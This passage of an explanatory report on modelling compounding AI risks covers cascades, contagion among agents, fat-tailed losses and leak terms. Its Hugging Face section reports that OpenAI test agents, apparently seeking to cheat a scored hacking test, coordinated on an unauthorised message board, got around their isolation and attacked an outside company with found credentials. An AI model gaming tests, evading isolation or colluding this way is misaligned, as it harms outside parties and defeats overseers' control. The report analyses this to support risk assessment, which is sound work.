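where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier failures, at times tᵢ. The function φ is the boost from each one, which fades with time. The total area under φ is m, and if m is below 1 the long-run rate is μ/(1 − m). With one spontaneous failure a month and an m of 0.5, there will be two failures a month on average.

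Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, explain that when the background rate is constant and m is below 1, m is also the share of events that earlier events triggered. This suggests that a company could estimate m from its incident records, but the estimate can easily be too low or too high.

*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) estimates m, the average number of events that each event directly triggers, from how much events bunch together. Over long periods, the variance of the number of events is 1/(1 − m)² times the mean, so it is four times the mean if m is 0.5 and a hundred times if m is 0.9. The method worked well on simulated data with about 4,500 periods, but its estimates were slightly too low because some triggered events fell in a later period than the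 events that triggered them. A bank that counts incidents monthly would need about 375 years to collect as many periods.

Estimates of m, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers, are too high if the background rate varies and the analyst assumes it is constant. If a bank's agents fail more often in the week after each software update, their failures will cluster even if none triggers another. Financial markets produce far more data than AI incidents do, yet *Packets, Transactions and Queues* cites estimates of m for changes in one US stock index future that range from about 0.9 to nearly 1. The expected size of a cascade is ten events when m is 0.9 and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

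Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about AI agents. A hidden common cause and contagion look alike in aggregate data, so they recommend varying which agents can communicate. A bank could do this before deployment by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without access to one another's work.

### The contagion threshold

Nagaraj and Lee also model contagion in a large network of agents. Each agent has c connections on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each connection with probability q. The branching ratio is β = cq. Below 1, an outbreak reaches only a handful of agents, however large the network is. Above 1, it may die out early, but otherwise it reaches a share S of all agents, where

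S = 1 − e^(−βS)

A β of 1.2 gives an outbreak that reaches 31% of agents, and a β of 2 gives one that reaches 80%.

The simplest defence is to divide the agents into isolated groups. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with a β of 2, four groups limit an outbreak to 20% of all agents and sixteen limit it to 5%. These figures assume that each agent keeps as many connections as before, all within its own group. If the organisation instead cuts the links between groups without replacing them, four groups would also lower β from 2 to 0.5, and no large outbreak could occur. But an attacker who compromises an agent in every group gets around the isolation.

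Agents can also spread a problem by persuading one another. An agent with no technical fault may follow a harmful request because it came from a colleague. If technical connections give a branching ratio of 0.8 and messages add 0.4, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak is possible, though someone auditing only the technical connections would have judged the network safe. The ratios add up only if a persuaded agent can then spread the problem both ways. If it can only persuade others, the larger ratio determines whether a large outbreak is possible, and 0.8 is below the threshold of 1.

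The 1/(1 − m) formula also applies when agents imitate one another. If each agent's losses rise by a share λ of its peers' average loss, the average loss is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without imitation, so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, find the same form in financial markets, where AI predictions affect prices and developers then retrain the AI on those prices. They estimate the feedback at 0.15 to 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. These values are far enough below 1 that moderate errors in them would not change the result much. But the estimate relies partly on how long prices stay away from fundamental value, and prices could do so for other reasons.

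Meng and Chen also argue that some feedback is hard to reverse. If traders lose skill while they rely on AI, cutting AI use back to its earlier level will not immediately restore the earlier market. A model of this must track human skill as it carries over from one period to the next.

### What agent-based simulation adds

The formulas above treat agents as interchangeable. An agent-based simulation instead gives each agent its own rules, information and connections, and updates the agents step by step. It can include agents that coordinate others, run out of time, or act only after several peers have acted.

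Small differences between individuals can determine how far a cascade spreads. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99, so everyone joins. If the second person instead needs two others, the riot stops at one person. The average threshold has barely changed, so a formula based on averages would not have predicted the different outcome.

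Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They suggest testing agents in simulation early on, before an organisation gradually exposes them to situations with real consequences.

But every rule in an agent-based simulation is another assumption. A simulation with 20 settings, each with three plausible values, has about 3.5 billion versions, and a cascade in one of them may be hard to explain. Using real language models instead of simple rules makes the behaviour more realistic but each run more expensive. If 1,000 agents each took 100 steps at one cent a step, a run would cost $1,000, and the 10,000 runs that the bank's small model needed would cost $10m. A sensible compromise is to simulate individual agents only if the formulas show that a system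 may be near the threshold. Meng and Chen similarly derive their main results from equations and use agent-based simulation to check them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

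| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | In earlier runs, agents gained administrator access to an internal software service and left messages for one another there |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI investigated, replaced the service with a clean copy and restarted its tests |
| July 8 | An agent started the main message board; 53 agents had posted within three hours and 76 within six |
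| July 10 | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials |
| July 11 | After one agent's discovery, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% |
| July 12 | Many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |

A model of independent agents could not have represented this. Suppose tests on isolated agents had shown that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outside company. With 30,000 independent agents, an analyst would expect three attackers, and 700 would be practically impossible. A higher probability could reproduce the total but not the sudden rise on July 11.

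Common causes explain more. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and all of them used the same software service. Many also had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. These conditions explain why so many agents looked for the same thing in the same place, but not why hundreds changed course after one agent's discovery, or how the agents together achieved things that, in METR's judgement, none could have achieved alone.

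Contagion explains both, but a single branching ratio would describe it poorly because the board let one agent reach hundreds at once, and a few agents coordinated many of the others. The number of agents on the board also grew more slowly after the first three hours, then rose again when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. An analyst who assumed a constant background rate would mistake some of the newly launched agents for contagion and overestimate m. The final count is also a poor measure of how far the attack could have spread, because many agents stopped before it had finished spreading.

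The most suitable model would therefore combine common causes with contagion over time. It would include nodes for the shared AI model, the impossible tasks and the message board, and simulate the agents individually. The messages of June 26 were evidence that agents could communicate, so an analyst who knew about them could have included that connection before the July tests, although estimating its strength would have been much harder.

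METR's account also has limits. Its investigators had access to slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The analysing agents made errors and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The incident then led to state inquiries and a lawsuit. Pennsylvania joined other states in demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on August 24 (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab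 has identified.

California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also wants $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. California's attorney general called the attack one of 80 known incidents, and counting each incident as one violation would give $200,000. Counting each of the 700 agents would give $1.75m. As with Cruise, the fines could matter much less than restrictions on the business.

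The lawsuit also illustrates both forms of compounding. The attack made legal action more likely, and a record of earlier incidents may make the outcome more expensive if the court accepts it as evidence of a pattern. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. A time-sliced model would therefore need a direct arrow from a failure to the next period's oversight, as well as a path through the regulator.

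### Whether compounding risks can be added up

Reid and colleagues write that multi-agent systems transform risk "rather than simply adding to it", and Meng and Chen write that the risk from AI adoption in markets is "not the sum of its parts". Neither statement necessarily means that compounding risks can never be added up.

Expected losses can always be added, provided they are finite. For any two losses X and Y, dependent or not,

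E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y]

The bank's expected loss is $3.46m, made up of $0.95m from failures, $1.22m from suspensions and $1.29m from the extra cost when both occur. Estimating each risk as if the other did not exist understates the total at $1.35m, with $0.95m for failures and $0.40m for suspensions. Expected losses can still be added when risks interact, but the interaction changes the probabilities and severities used to calculate them.

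The same is true of agents that imitate one another. Suppose each of 100 agents would lose $0.18m a year on average if it worked alone, and λ is 0.5. If the analyst tests them separately, the expected total is $18m. When they work together, each loses $0.36m on average, for a total of $36m. Nagaraj and Lee call this harm "a fixed point rather than a sum" because each agent's loss depends on the others' losses. Once the analyst has solved for those losses, though, the total is still their sum.

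A stronger objection is that some harms have no common unit. Nagaraj and Lee keep financial losses separate from breaches of privacy, since adding them would require a price for privacy. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject a single equation for all catastrophic AI risks because different routes to catastrophe have different causes and need different safeguards. They also point out that evidence for one step does not establish the next. These are good reasons to model each route and report each kind of harm separately, but losses in the same unit can still be added.

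The benefits of separate safeguards cannot simply be added together. Eliminating failures would save the bank $3.06m a year, leaving only the $0.40m lost to suspensions with other causes. Eliminating suspensions instead would save $2.51m. These savings sum to $5.57m, but doing both cannot save more than the $3.46m the bank expects to lose each year.

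## Fat-tailed losses

Adding up expected losses works only if they are finite, and some loss distributions have no finite average. The example has so far fixed the bank's loss at $60m whenever a failure and a suspension coincide. A real event of this kind might cost $20m or $2bn, and whether the bank should deploy can depend on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases.

A loss X has a fat tail if, for large values of x,

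P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α)

where C is a constant and the tail index α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. Doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by 2^α, however large the loss already is. With an α of 1.5, losses above $200m are 2.8 times rarer than losses above $100m, and losses above $2bn are 2.8 times rarer than losses above $1bn. A lower α means a fatter tail. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, for which P(X > x) is exactly (θ/x)^α above a minimum loss θ.

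A distribution can have a high variance or be very skewed without having a fat tail. If losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100m, the probability of a loss at least $1bn above the average is less than 1 in 10²³. The bank's losses were very skewed when they could not exceed $60m, but that limit meant they had no fat tail.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution, is harder to tell apart from a power law. If the median loss is $1m and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, losses above $100m are 12 times rarer than losses above $10m, losses above $1bn are 39 times rarer than that, and losses above $10bn are another 134 times rarer. A power law with an α of 1.5 would give a factor of 32 each time. Both distributions may fit records that stop at $1bn about equally well, but they give very different probabilities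 for a $100bn loss.

### What fat tails do to averages

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that a Pareto distribution has infinite variance if α is 2 or less and an infinite mean if α is 1 or less. The table shows Pareto losses with a minimum of $1m.

| α | Average | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall | Share of total loss from the costliest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
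| 3 | $1.5m | $4.6m | $7m | 5% |
| 2 | $2m | $10m | $20m | 10% |
| 1.5 | $3m | $22m | $65m | 22% |
| 1.1 | $11m | $66m | $724m | 66% |
| 0.7 | Infinite | $720m | Infinite | No fixed share |

If α is above 1, the average of all Pareto losses above any level is α/(α − 1) times that level. The largest fraction q of losses therefore makes up a fraction q^(1 − 1/α) of the total. For example, when α = 2, the largest 1% of losses make up √0.01, or 10%, of the total.

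When losses have an infinite average, the average of n losses tends to keep growing as n grows, even though each loss is finite. This happens because ever larger losses arrive too often for the ordinary ones to bring the average back down.

Fat tails can also reverse the usual benefit of spreading risks, even when no shared AI model or other common cause links the losses. Far enough into the tail, the value at risk of n independent losses combined is about n^(1/α) times that of one. An insurer with 100 customers would therefore need about a fifth as much capital per customer as an insurer with one if α is 1.5, but about seven times as much if α is 0.7. Chen and Wang report that for independent Pareto losses with an α of 1 or less, anyone who prefers smaller losses should avoid diversifying.

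### What fat tails do to a simulation

The usual standard error, s/√N, relies on a finite variance. If α is between 1 and 2, the running average of a simulation still converges on the right answer, but its typical error shrinks only in proportion to N^(1/α − 1). Halving the error takes four times as many runs when the variance is finite, eight times as many when α is 1.5, and 2,048 times as many when α is 1.1. The running average drifts downwards for long stretches, then jumps when a run produces a huge loss.

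Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1m. The true average is $11m, but 43% of it comes from the largest 1 in 10,000 losses, and there is a 37% chance that her simulation contains none of these. If it contains none, her estimated average would be about $6.2m, with a standard error of about $0.5m. Her 95% interval would end near $7.2m, far below the true average. A second simulation would have the same 37% chance of missing the largest losses.

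If α is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite, so extra runs do not help to estimate it. With an α of 0.7, 100 times as many runs typically give an average about seven times higher. Simulation can still estimate percentiles such as value at risk, which remain finite.

Suppose a failure and a suspension together cost the bank at least $20m, with the cost following a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5. The average cost is still $60m, so the expected loss is still $3.46m. The 95% expected shortfall is also still $54.4m, because the worst 5% of years include every such event. But one year in a thousand now costs more than $245m.

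The decision is very sensitive to α. If α is 2, the average combined cost of a failure and a suspension falls to $40m, and deployment earns an average of $0.40m a year. If α is 1.2, the average combined cost is $120m, and deployment loses an average of $3.04m a year. Deployment breaks even when α is about 1.7.

A bounded distribution excludes the tail from the simulation. Suppose an expert gives $431m as the highest plausible cost. In the model with an α of 1.5, 1% of these events cost more than that and account for 22% of the total cost. An analyst who fitted all the smaller losses perfectly but allowed nothing larger would get an average cost of about $48m, and deployment would appear to earn $0.07m a year.

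A PERT distribution whose lowest and most likely values are both $20m, and whose highest is $431m, has a mean of $88m. It would therefore overstate the average loss, yet rule out any loss above $431m. Murray and colleagues use bounded distributions in their cybercrime models and acknowledge that they probably understate risks with fat tails.

### Extreme value methods

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. One of its main results is that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss exceeds the threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds it at all, is

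(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential distribution, and if ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume a fat tail in advance.

To apply this, an analyst chooses a threshold, estimates how often losses exceed it, and fits the distribution to the excesses. The threshold should be high enough to exclude ordinary losses, which would distort the fit, but low enough to leave enough losses to fit.

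The Hill estimator is a simpler way to estimate α. It takes the k largest losses, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the k, and divides 1 by the result. For losses of $100m, $50m, $20m and $10m, the ratios are 10, 5, 2 and 1, their logarithms average 1.15, and the estimate of α is 0.87. If the largest loss were $200m, the estimate would fall only to 0.75, while the average loss would rise from $45m to $70m.

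Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1–5% of losses and checking that the estimate of α stays stable as the number of losses used, k, changes. It is not always stable. Even in good conditions, the standard error is about α/√k. With 100 large losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 1.8, so the bank could not tell whether α was above or below its break-even value. Collecting 100 cases of a failure followed by a suspension would take about 2,300 agent-years.

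A simulation can combine ordinary and extreme losses in a mixture that draws from a generalised Pareto distribution with a small probability ε, and otherwise from a distribution that fits everyday losses. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) suggests a lognormal distribution for the everyday costs of heavily used software subscriptions and a generalised Pareto tail for catastrophes. Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* proposes a similar mixture for AI, in which experts use their judgement to set ε and the tail's shape parameter ξ. This makes the assumption about the tail explicit, so others can question it, but adds no evidence for it.

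When α is uncertain, reporting results for several values is better than averaging over them. An analyst who assigns even a 1% probability to an α of 0.9 will get an infinite expected loss, whatever she believes about the other 99%. Chen and Wang also mention range value at risk, which averages the losses between two percentiles, such as the 95th and the 99.5th. It stays finite for any α because it leaves out the most extreme cases, so an analyst should report the likelihood of those cases separately.

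Sometimes it is reasonable to assume that individual losses have no fat tail. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) uses a normal approximation for an insurer's losses from a cloud outage, assuming that the danger comes from the number of customers affected and not from the size of any one claim. That assumption seems sensible for policies with low limits, but it would be a poor one for a bank that bears its own losses in full.

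### Tail estimates for cyber and operational losses

Published estimates of α for losses similar to those from AI are often below 1. The first three rows of the table come from studies that Chen and Wang review.

| Losses | Published α | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7–1.2 | Money |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | Money |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 | Money |
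| Cyber events with several victims | 0.74 | Number of insured victims |
| AI incidents | None | Mostly severity categories |

For the banks, six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two significantly so. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that such models can fit some data better than the alternatives, but nobody can be certain that real losses come from a distribution with an infinite mean.

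In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) used a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events. Only 3,792 records, fewer than 3%, gave both the monetary loss and the company details they needed. Malicious data breaches cost an average of $24.9m but a median of $0.53m. Hill estimates for most types of event were below 0.5, and Malavasi and colleagues concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

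That conclusion seems too strong. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and median as the malicious breaches has a finite mean, yet the Hill estimator would give an α of about 0.45 from the larger half of the losses and about 0.86 from the largest 5%. Disclosure can also distort the estimate, since a true α of 1.0 will look like 0.7 if a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to become public. The records show that a few events account for much of the total, but the exact α, and whether it is below 1, are much less certain.

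Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied events that hit several organisations at once. They used an AI model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. They fitted a power law with a probability density exponent of 1.74, so α is 0.74. The power law passed their test of fit, but a lognormal fitted slightly, though not significantly, better on average.

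They then estimated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, costing perhaps $200bn, would occur about once in 206 years. When they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years. The number of victims is an imperfect measure of cost, as one event that cost over $1bn ranked seventh by victims. Henderson and colleagues present the $200bn as a worst case that insurers could bear, but their model allows larger losses. With an α of 0.74, an event ten times larger is only 5.5 times rarer, so larger events contribute more to the average loss.

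*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports a power law for losses from thefts and other exploits in decentralised finance, with fewer than 50 incidents causing about 80% of the losses it examined. It treats a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of the power law, but in the test that Henderson and colleagues used, a value below 0.1 counts against a power law. The shape of the tail is therefore unclear, although the losses are clearly concentrated in a few incidents.

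### Whether AI incident records support an estimate

No AI incident database yet supports an estimate of α for financial losses. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of ten kinds of harm in ordered categories. These ratings can be used to rank incidents, but estimating α requires knowing whether a severe incident costs ten or a thousand times as much as a moderate one. The paper finds that severity is most concentrated for harms such as environmental and infrastructure damage, which is useful for setting priorities but is not evidence of a power law.

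More records of the same kind would not solve the problem. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of millions of news items and grouped reports of the same AI incident. Their data include severity categories, but news coverage favours events that interest the public, so the data may miss a costly error inside a bank.

Insurance claims would be better evidence, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states that there are no records yet of closed claims for AI agents. The paper therefore assigns costs to agents' actions using documented rules about the customer, the task and the assets at risk. In a test on 1,000 real coding traces, controls based on these rules reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The size of this reduction depends on the assumed costs.

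The case for fat-tailed AI losses therefore rests on an analogy with cyber and operational losses, supported by some plausible mechanisms such as cascades. If each failure triggers exactly one other on average, the number of failures in a cascade follows a power law with an α of 0.5. If the average is 0.9, cascade sizes follow nearly the same power law up to a hundred or so failures, but much larger cascades are far rarer than under that power law. People's reactions may also limit the damage. Henderson and colleagues note that as news of the NotPetya cyberattack spread, companies not yet hit switched off their computers.

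### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Trout and colleagues claim that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use while the largest losses are growing. Their incident index averages the growth of four series: reports in a public incident database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as those on banned accounts and harmful content. Their usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text and other data that AI models process, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

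The ratio still fell in most of the checks. Removing any one series left the 2025 ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions with one or two series removed. But these checks cannot correct a bias that several series share. If companies and journalists report a shrinking fraction of failures as AI becomes routine, the ratio will fall even if AI is no more reliable.

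Trout and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The index has only three annual points, some of the 2023 data are missing, and consumer products dominate the usage figures. The incident figures mix actual harms with attempts that companies blocked and allegations that courts have not decided. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. Stricter detection could explain why it did not fall further.

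The evidence that losses are growing consists of examples. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues also cite lawsuits over deaths, and AI models that can find serious software flaws.

The largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses, even if their distribution stays the same. Four times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss 2.5 times bigger if the tail exponent α is 1.5, and about seven times bigger if α is 0.7. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is far greater than either, but we can't tell from a few selected cases, some of them only allegations, whether α has changed. The possible losses have probably grown, because companies now give AI systems more consequential work.

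Even if both claims are correct, they don't establish whether overall risk is rising or falling. If incidents per use fall by 80%, the expected loss per use still rises when the average loss per incident becomes more than five times as large. A few extreme events could easily determine that average.

### Do fat tails make expected losses useless?

Some people conclude that expected losses are no guide to decisions like the bank's. The argument has three premises:

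1. Losses from the deployment have an α of 1 or less, or at least nobody can rule this out.
2. With such an α the expected loss is infinite, and with an α slightly above 1 it is finite but practically impossible to estimate.
3. Expected losses cannot rank two options if they are infinite or unknown.

The mathematics in the second premise is sound. The claim about α is much weaker for AI, because it rests on analogy. The cautious version of that claim, that nobody can rule out an infinite mean, is hard to refute, but it also applies to many things other than AI. A bank that keeps its human staff still faces operational losses, for which published values of α are also around 1. If deploying AI leaves the largest of those losses unchanged, they affect both options equally, and the bank can compare the options on the remaining losses.

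Chen and Wang agree with the common objection that no company can lose an infinite amount, but they warn that capping losses in the model can give varying or misleading results. Suppose α is 0.7 and a failure and a suspension together cost the bank at least $20m. The average cost is $169m if losses are capped at $1bn and $812m if they are capped at $100bn. The bank should stay out in either case, even though the expected loss has no reliable value.

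The reply is stronger when a contract sets the limit. If the bank could never pay more than $60m for such an event, the event would cost it $46m on average and deployment would earn $0.14m a year, before paying for that protection. Gomes explains that a cap replaces the whole tail with a single probability of paying the maximum. But the cap limits only what the bank pays, and an insurer, the bank's customers or the government would bear the rest. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes above $50bn.

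Options can also be ranked without any limit on losses. If one option is less likely than another to exceed a loss of any given size, it is better whether or not the average losses are finite. Chen and Wang also describe the overtaking criterion, which compares two options percentile by percentile and adds up the differences. If two options have the same infinite-mean losses but one costs an extra $1m, the difference is $1m.

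The overtaking criterion doesn't help when an AI agent prevents many small losses but adds a rare, fat-tailed one. If the added loss has an infinite mean, the criterion rejects the agent however improbable the loss is and however much the agent earns. Few people would accept such a rule. Similarly, the St. Petersburg lottery pays $2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ for every positive whole number n, so its expected payoff is infinite, but Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

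Even when losses have a finite limit, the average is not a sufficient guide, because the limit may itself be catastrophic. If a loss of $1bn would destroy the bank, the annual probability that a failure and a suspension together cost that much is about 1 in 8,200 with an α of 1.5, 1 in 1,700 with an α of 1.1, and 1 in 360 with an α of 0.7. The bank can compare these figures with the risk of ruin it will accept. A safeguard that halved the probability of failure would halve all of them.

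## Unknown unknowns and incomplete models

The bank's estimated chance of losing $1bn in a year ranged from 1 in 8,200 to 1 in 360, depending on the tail. Those figures assume that such a loss requires both a failure and a suspension, because the model has no other way to produce one. The probabilities of its eight scenarios add up to 1, so any event that nobody listed has zero probability in the model.

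### Four kinds of uncertainty

The bank may be uncertain about a parameter, about the structure of its diagram, about how likely a known event is, or about which events are possible at all. People often treat these kinds of uncertainty as the same, although a simulation handles them very differently.

| What is uncertain | Example | What a simulation can do |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter | Whether the regulator suspends 30% or 90% of agents that fail under weak oversight | Draw the value in an outer loop |
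| The structure | Whether a failure itself makes a suspension more likely | Run each diagram and average the results |
| The probability of a known event | Whether the legislature will ban AI agents from making payments | Show the result for any probability the analyst chooses |
| Which events are possible | Something nobody has thought of | Nothing, since its probability in the model is zero |

Averaging over structures can hide a conflict between their results, as averaging over lenient and strict regulators did. The bank's expected loss is $3.46m with the arrow from Failure to Suspension and $2.45m without it, so deployment is worthwhile only in the second case. If the analyst thinks the two structures are equally likely, the average loss is about $2.95m and deployment appears to earn $0.05m.

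In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for estimating them. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes experts in the 1950s who treated reactor accidents as a case of uncertainty. They refused to give a probability because they thought a number would lend credence to the idea that anyone could calculate one.

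Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because anyone who has to bet on an event reveals a probability for it. But other people need not accept that probability. Suppose a perfect audit has found strong oversight, so the bank expects to earn $1.62m from deployment, and a ban on AI payments would cost it $50m. Deployment then pays if the probability of a ban is below about 3.2%. Directors who put it at 0.1% and 2% can still agree to deploy. If one says 1% and another 10%, more simulation won't settle their disagreement, and the bank needs a way of deciding that doesn't rely on a single agreed probability.

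Unlisted events are worse, because nobody knows there is anything to disagree about. However, an unforeseen cause does less damage to a model than an unforeseen outcome. If the bank took its 5% probability of failure under strong oversight from the records of similar agents, that figure already includes failures whose causes nobody had predicted, but it leaves them out if an analyst built it up from a list of known causes.

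### The leak term

Analysts can correct a list of causes by adding a leak term, a probability for whatever the list omits. In a noisy-OR table it acts as one more cause, p₀, which is always present:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the bank lists three causes of failure: bad input data, which has a 2% chance of causing a failure in a year under strong oversight, and a software fault and fraud, which have a 1% chance each. Together they give a failure probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0395. If the true total is 0.05, the leak must be 1 − 0.95/0.9605, or about 0.011.

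This calculation needs the total, which is what the analyst was trying to estimate. The known causes don't give the size of the leak, so the analyst has to get it from outside the model. Leaving the leak out is probably worse, because that sets it to zero, as SaferAI did in its cybercrime models.

If the leak stands for unlisted outcomes as well as unlisted causes, it also needs a cost. A 2.7% chance of an unlisted event costing $60m would cancel the bank's $1.62m profit, as would a 0.16% chance of one costing $1bn. The bank's existing staff can also cause unlisted events, so only the difference between their leak and the new system's should affect the choice. A new kind of system probably has the larger leak, but this is a judgement about novelty that no calculation supports.

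### Where the number could come from

The bank could estimate the leak, which is the probability of an incident from a cause the model doesn't list, by comparing an earlier list of scenarios with later incidents. If 6 out of 40 incidents fell outside the list, it covered 85% of them, and an analyst whose known causes add up to 4% a year might add a leak of about 0.7%.

The count depends heavily on how broadly the list describes each scenario. "Agents break out of their test environment" covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but only a far more detailed list would have included hundreds of agents organising through a message board. Broad scenarios make a list look complete, but they are little help in estimating how much an incident would cost or working out how to prevent it.

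Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new without first listing the possibilities. The probability that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many species they have yet to find. Suppose banks record 50 agent failures in 500 agent-years, and eight kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once. The probability that the next failure is of a new kind is then about 8/50, or 16%, and new kinds occur at a rate of about 8/500, or 1.6%, per agent-year.

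Good–Turing estimates also depend on how failures are categorized. If investigators describe 50 failures in so much detail that each is unique, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 100%, but if they label them all "agent error", it is zero. The method also doesn't estimate how much a new kind of failure will cost, and the rarest kinds may be the most expensive.

The rule of three does not use categories. It is a shortcut for the calculation that put a limit of about 14% a year on suspensions without a failure. After n independent trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. After a thousand such trials, the rate could still be up to about 0.3%. This limit covers every cause, listed or not, so if the known causes add up to 0.1%, unlisted causes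 (the leak) could add anything from zero to about 0.2%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions a similar limit for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years restricts how high the risk can have been. Such limits are loose, though, because supporting a claim that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

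Tests of AI systems also violate the assumption that the trials are independent and alike. A thousand tests of one model are all affected by the same defects, and a test in March may not reveal a fault that appears only in year-end payments. If the provider changes the model after 750 tests, only the last 250 describe the current version, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 1.2%. Attackers increase the risk further by searching for cases that the tests missed.

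Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standard failure-rate calculations are insufficient for AI. Engineers can combine the failure rates of generators and transformers, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with their own rates. Fine-tuning and new releases also change how it makes decisions. The researchers compare modelling such a system to modelling a controller whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, and they advise leaving an ample buffer in the estimate. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the buffer should be.

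### When the whole argument may be flawed

A leak term repairs a model that is otherwise sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what to do when the model itself may be wrong. They point out that a risk report gives only the probability of an event X if its argument A is sound. The probability that people actually need is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

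Suppose a model gives an accident a probability of one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is seriously flawed, and the accident has a 1% probability if it is. The total is then

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possible flaw, so lowering the model's own estimate to one in a billion would hardly change the total.

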